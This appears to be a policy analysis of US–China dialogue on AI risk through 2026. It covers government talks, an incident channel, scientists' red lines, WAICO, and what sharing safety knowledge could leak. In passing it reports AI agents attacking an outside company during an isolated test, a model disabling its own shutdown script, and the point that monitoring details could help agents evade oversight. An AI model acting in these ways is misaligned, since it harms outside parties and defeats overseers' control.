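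The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026. According to Gewirtz, Washington was responsible for much of the gap, since JD Vance and other senior Trump officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's mind by showing that dangerous hacking ability already existed. Beijing at first suspected that Mythos was American hype. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing then began to worry about American companies keeping such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed. If both accounts are right, Mythos did more to restart the talks than two years of calls for them.

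In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but the governments formally established the dialogue only in September, at the leaders' next summit. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match almost word for word, except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't limited to systems that outperform people at everything. In both texts the governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" without naming a risk.

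Chinese experts have been more specific. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows how this could happen. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during what was supposed to be an isolated test. If the company had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to judge quickly whether Washington was behind the attack, and a phone call might have helped. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has made clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what it would tell the other side.

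Earlier direct lines have a poor record. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Sun is more hopeful about the AI channel because it requires only that both governments accept they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other. Another weakness is that a government can't report an accident it doesn't know about, and American companies have no general duty to report accidents to their government. Lim and Kok consider the absence of companies from the plan a key gap.

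Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, but no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also gave two versions of it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a battle ordered by a general, but the first would not.

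The Chinese account was even vaguer. Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged Trump to work with China to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even the broad version of the agreement could mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends.

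The dialogue could still produce something more practical. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, but press reports do not make clear whether a separate session took place there. An exchange on testing would matter because Chinese laboratories do far less voluntary testing for severe risks than American ones. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that this is partly because heavy regulatory duties leave Chinese companies with little appetite for extra tests.

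### What the scientists agreed

Scientists kept meeting while the governments weren't talking. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists and policy experts from China and the West, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The first four meetings each ended with a joint statement:

| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
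| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against self-replication, power-seeking, deception, and help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International plans for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |

The Beijing red lines have had the clearest influence on later work. Four months after the Beijing meeting, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab proposed yellow and red lines for AI development at a conference in Shanghai. The Fudan researchers then tested whether models crossed the red line on self-replication. In July 2025, the month of the Shanghai meeting, the lab and Concordia AI published their risk framework, which uses yellow and red lines. Scientists from the lab also signed the Shanghai statement,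 according to Concordia AI.

The idea therefore went from an unofficial meeting into Chinese research and a voluntary framework within about 16 months. The meeting may not be the only cause, because people in Beijing could also have read the thresholds for dangerous abilities that Anthropic had published in September 2023. The idea hasn't reached most companies, and no rule requires them to apply the thresholds. Concordia AI names only one founder of a Chinese AI company among the Shanghai signatories, Zhu Yibo of StepFun, which isn't one of the seven companies that make most of the strongest models.

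These meetings also give foreign scientists access to officials. Around the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the 24-member Politburo. The official accounts of his meetings with them mention safety but not which risks they discussed.

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 came from a single meeting of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from Tsinghua, OpenAI and Anthropic. It divides safety research into three parts: assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. The participants agreed on a list of problems to study, so any effect should appear in research grants and papers. Measuring it would require comparing those from before and after the meeting.

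Governments have a more direct part in the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley. Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel nominated by about 30 governments, including China's, comments on the drafts. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Chinese policy advisers use it. On 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published an essay that cited the report as evidence that AI abilities were advancing quickly and that managing the risks was a global matter. The think tank has long had ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. A citation is a small effect, but few foreign documents on AI safety are more likely to have reached people who advise the security services.

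In July 2025 the Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments added a promise to join global dialogues and share their experience of assessing risks. They also promised to pay more attention to misuse, but dropped the earlier text's mention of AI agents and robots. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples too general to show what any one company does.

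### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's own international body, WAICO, grew from 29 founding members at its launch in July 2026 to 38 by November, and China was the first to ratify its treaty (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November (Klerk.ru, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*).

WAICO's powers look modest. A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. SESEC lists the priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching AI supply with demand, and supporting the United Nations. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards. Neither description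 mentions a power to inspect laboratories, test models or penalise members.

In 2025 a Nature editorial, quoted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*, urged governments to join WAICO, arguing that a global body to coordinate AI regulation was in every country's interest. A narrower argument concerns safety. WAICO's members are likely to use a lot of Chinese AI, and Veronika Blablová writes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that the organisation could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models. At present she sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries.

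In the same article, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 gives the main argument for staying out. He argues that an institution that trains officials, convenes governments and sets standards gradually shapes what counts as best practice, and that this one would increase acceptance of state control over information. No G7 or EU country signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

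Joining could also cause trouble with Washington. According to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries against "duplicative initiatives", although the letter didn't name WAICO and had not been sent by August. China has invited the United States to join, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports, and has reportedly invited the European Commission too.

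Joining WAICO currently offers little to a government that mainly wants to prevent severe harm. China is the only member with companies near the frontier, and a vote on the council wouldn't give Brazil or Serbia any say over Moonshot's next release. Large customers don't need a treaty to ask for test results before they buy. Observer status, which the council can grant to any state, would let a sceptical government follow the work on standards without endorsing the organisation. Full membership would be worth reconsidering if WAICO set up a working group on dangerous abilities and published its tests.

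### How safety knowledge can help a rival

Critics of contact worry most that China will learn something useful, since some safety techniques also make models better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the answers that people rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published an influential version of it in 2017, and it later helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots. RAND notes that the same technique can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. The technique is a good example of safety research that raised capability, but Chinese companies could learn it from published papers without any safety dialogue.

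Sharing tests carries a different risk. A test of hacking ability consists of tasks and a program that scores the attempts. A developer can run a model on those tasks thousands of times and reward it whenever it succeeds, which teaches it the skill the test was meant to detect. The tasks and scoring program are therefore sensitive, while general advice, such as how many attempts to allow or when in development to test, is much less sensitive. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people who run such tests disagree about which information is too sensitive to share, but that sharing fairly high-level information looks feasible.

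Exchanges can also expose weaknesses. If an American laboratory explained how its software catches agents that misbehave, a hostile government would know how to evade it. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help anyone who wants to misuse it. China would take the same risks if it shared such details.

Chinese researchers may well discover most of these things on their own. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Chinese models are about six months behind, so an insight that saved their developers one month would close a sixth of the gap.

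RAND would therefore keep to procedures, while Bucknall and colleagues also see room for joint work on verification, which is technical but does little to make a model more capable. Applying both sets of reasoning to common subjects gives roughly this picture, though the ratings are judgements and nobody has measured them:

| Subject | Could it raise capability? | Could it expose weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|
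| Incident reporting and emergency contacts | Hardly | Only if reports describe flaws nobody has fixed |
| Risk frameworks, red lines, running a safety institute | Hardly | Hardly |
| Shared protocols for carrying out tests | A little | A little |
| Research on verifying an agreement | A little | Somewhat, once inspectors enter data centres |
| Research into how models work internally | Yes, it has inspired more efficient designs | A little |
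| Tasks and scoring programs for dangerous abilities | Yes, directly | Somewhat, by showing what testers miss |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards, details of monitoring | A little | Yes, directly |

China's experience with incident reporting comes from its own AI regulations. All three that were in force when RAND wrote in January 2025 required some form of reporting.

### The costs so far

RAND warns of what might happen, but its commentary cites no safety exchange that gave China a useful capability. The harm that critics document, as in the Human Rights Foundation's study, comes from general research ties. That harm is a reason to screen partners, but not to cancel a workshop on incident reporting.

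This is limited reassurance because there have been few official talks, the scientists' dialogues have mostly covered published ideas, and a government that discovered a leak might keep it secret. The risk would also grow if engagement moved from statements to shared testing, which would give participants something worth stealing.

The political drawbacks are easier to see. Several Chinese contacts complained to Graylin and colleagues about American trade blacklists. The goodwill gesture they requested most was taking companies off those lists, and they said Washington would give up little by doing so. American officials haven't loosened chip controls in exchange for the AI talks. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing still went ahead with the meeting.

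Beijing has, however, broken off talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024 it suspended arms control discussions with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same to an AI dialogue between the two governments. Accusations can also end an exchange whether or not it did any harm, as happened with the visits between nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. Scientists who depend on an official programme for their contacts would lose them if it ended, which is a good reason to keep unofficial meetings separate.

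### Whether contact made the difference

No one can know what would have happened since 2023 without the meetings, but the gap in official talks allows a rough comparison. While the US and Chinese governments weren't discussing AI risk, Shanghai AI Lab published its framework and TC260, the standards committee, added more on misuse and loss of control to its own, so Chinese concern about severe risks could grow without official talks. The gap can't show whether the scientists' meetings mattered, because those continued.

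TC260's work suggests that outside ideas have the best chance when officials have taken up an issue but haven't yet decided what they think of it. In September 2025 people involved in the policy process told Sheehan that this was true of the new safety issues. A year later the committee's third version treated loss of control in detail, so someone's arguments or evidence had influenced officials in the meantime. The fast improvement in models, and Mythos in particular, probably account for much of the change, since they also worried officials in Washington, who didn't need a foreign dialogue to understand the danger.

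Specific details are better evidence of what contact has produced than general concern is, because an analyst can trace where they came from. The red lines are fairly specific. But the third version's example of a model that disabled its own shutdown script closely resembles experiments that American researchers had put online, so the drafters could have learned of it by reading. The most striking change in a Chinese company's behaviour was Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3. This was a smaller version of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, and Z.ai could have got the idea from the news.

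If Chinese researchers and companies learn this much by reading, contact should matter most for things they can't get from documents. Leaders have to answer a direct request, as with the nuclear promise. Contact can also encourage new institutions, as when foreign scientists' comments helped start CnAISDA. It could also teach practical skill in running dangerous tests, though there is the least evidence of this. Contact has probably sped up the spread of ideas and the creation of institutions in China by some months, perhaps more. There is little sign so far that it has changed how the main companies test or release their models.

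Organisers could learn more than they do now about what their programmes achieve. Before a dialogue, they could write down what they hope it will change, for instance that two participating companies will publish tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons within a year, and then check whether it happened. Comparing companies that attended with those that didn't would make the meetings look more effective than they were, because the more careful companies are the most likely to come. This problem is easier to avoid with fellowships, because most have more good applicants than places. An organiser could follow the Chinese researchers who just missed a place as well as those who just got one, and see how many in each group were still working on safety three years later.
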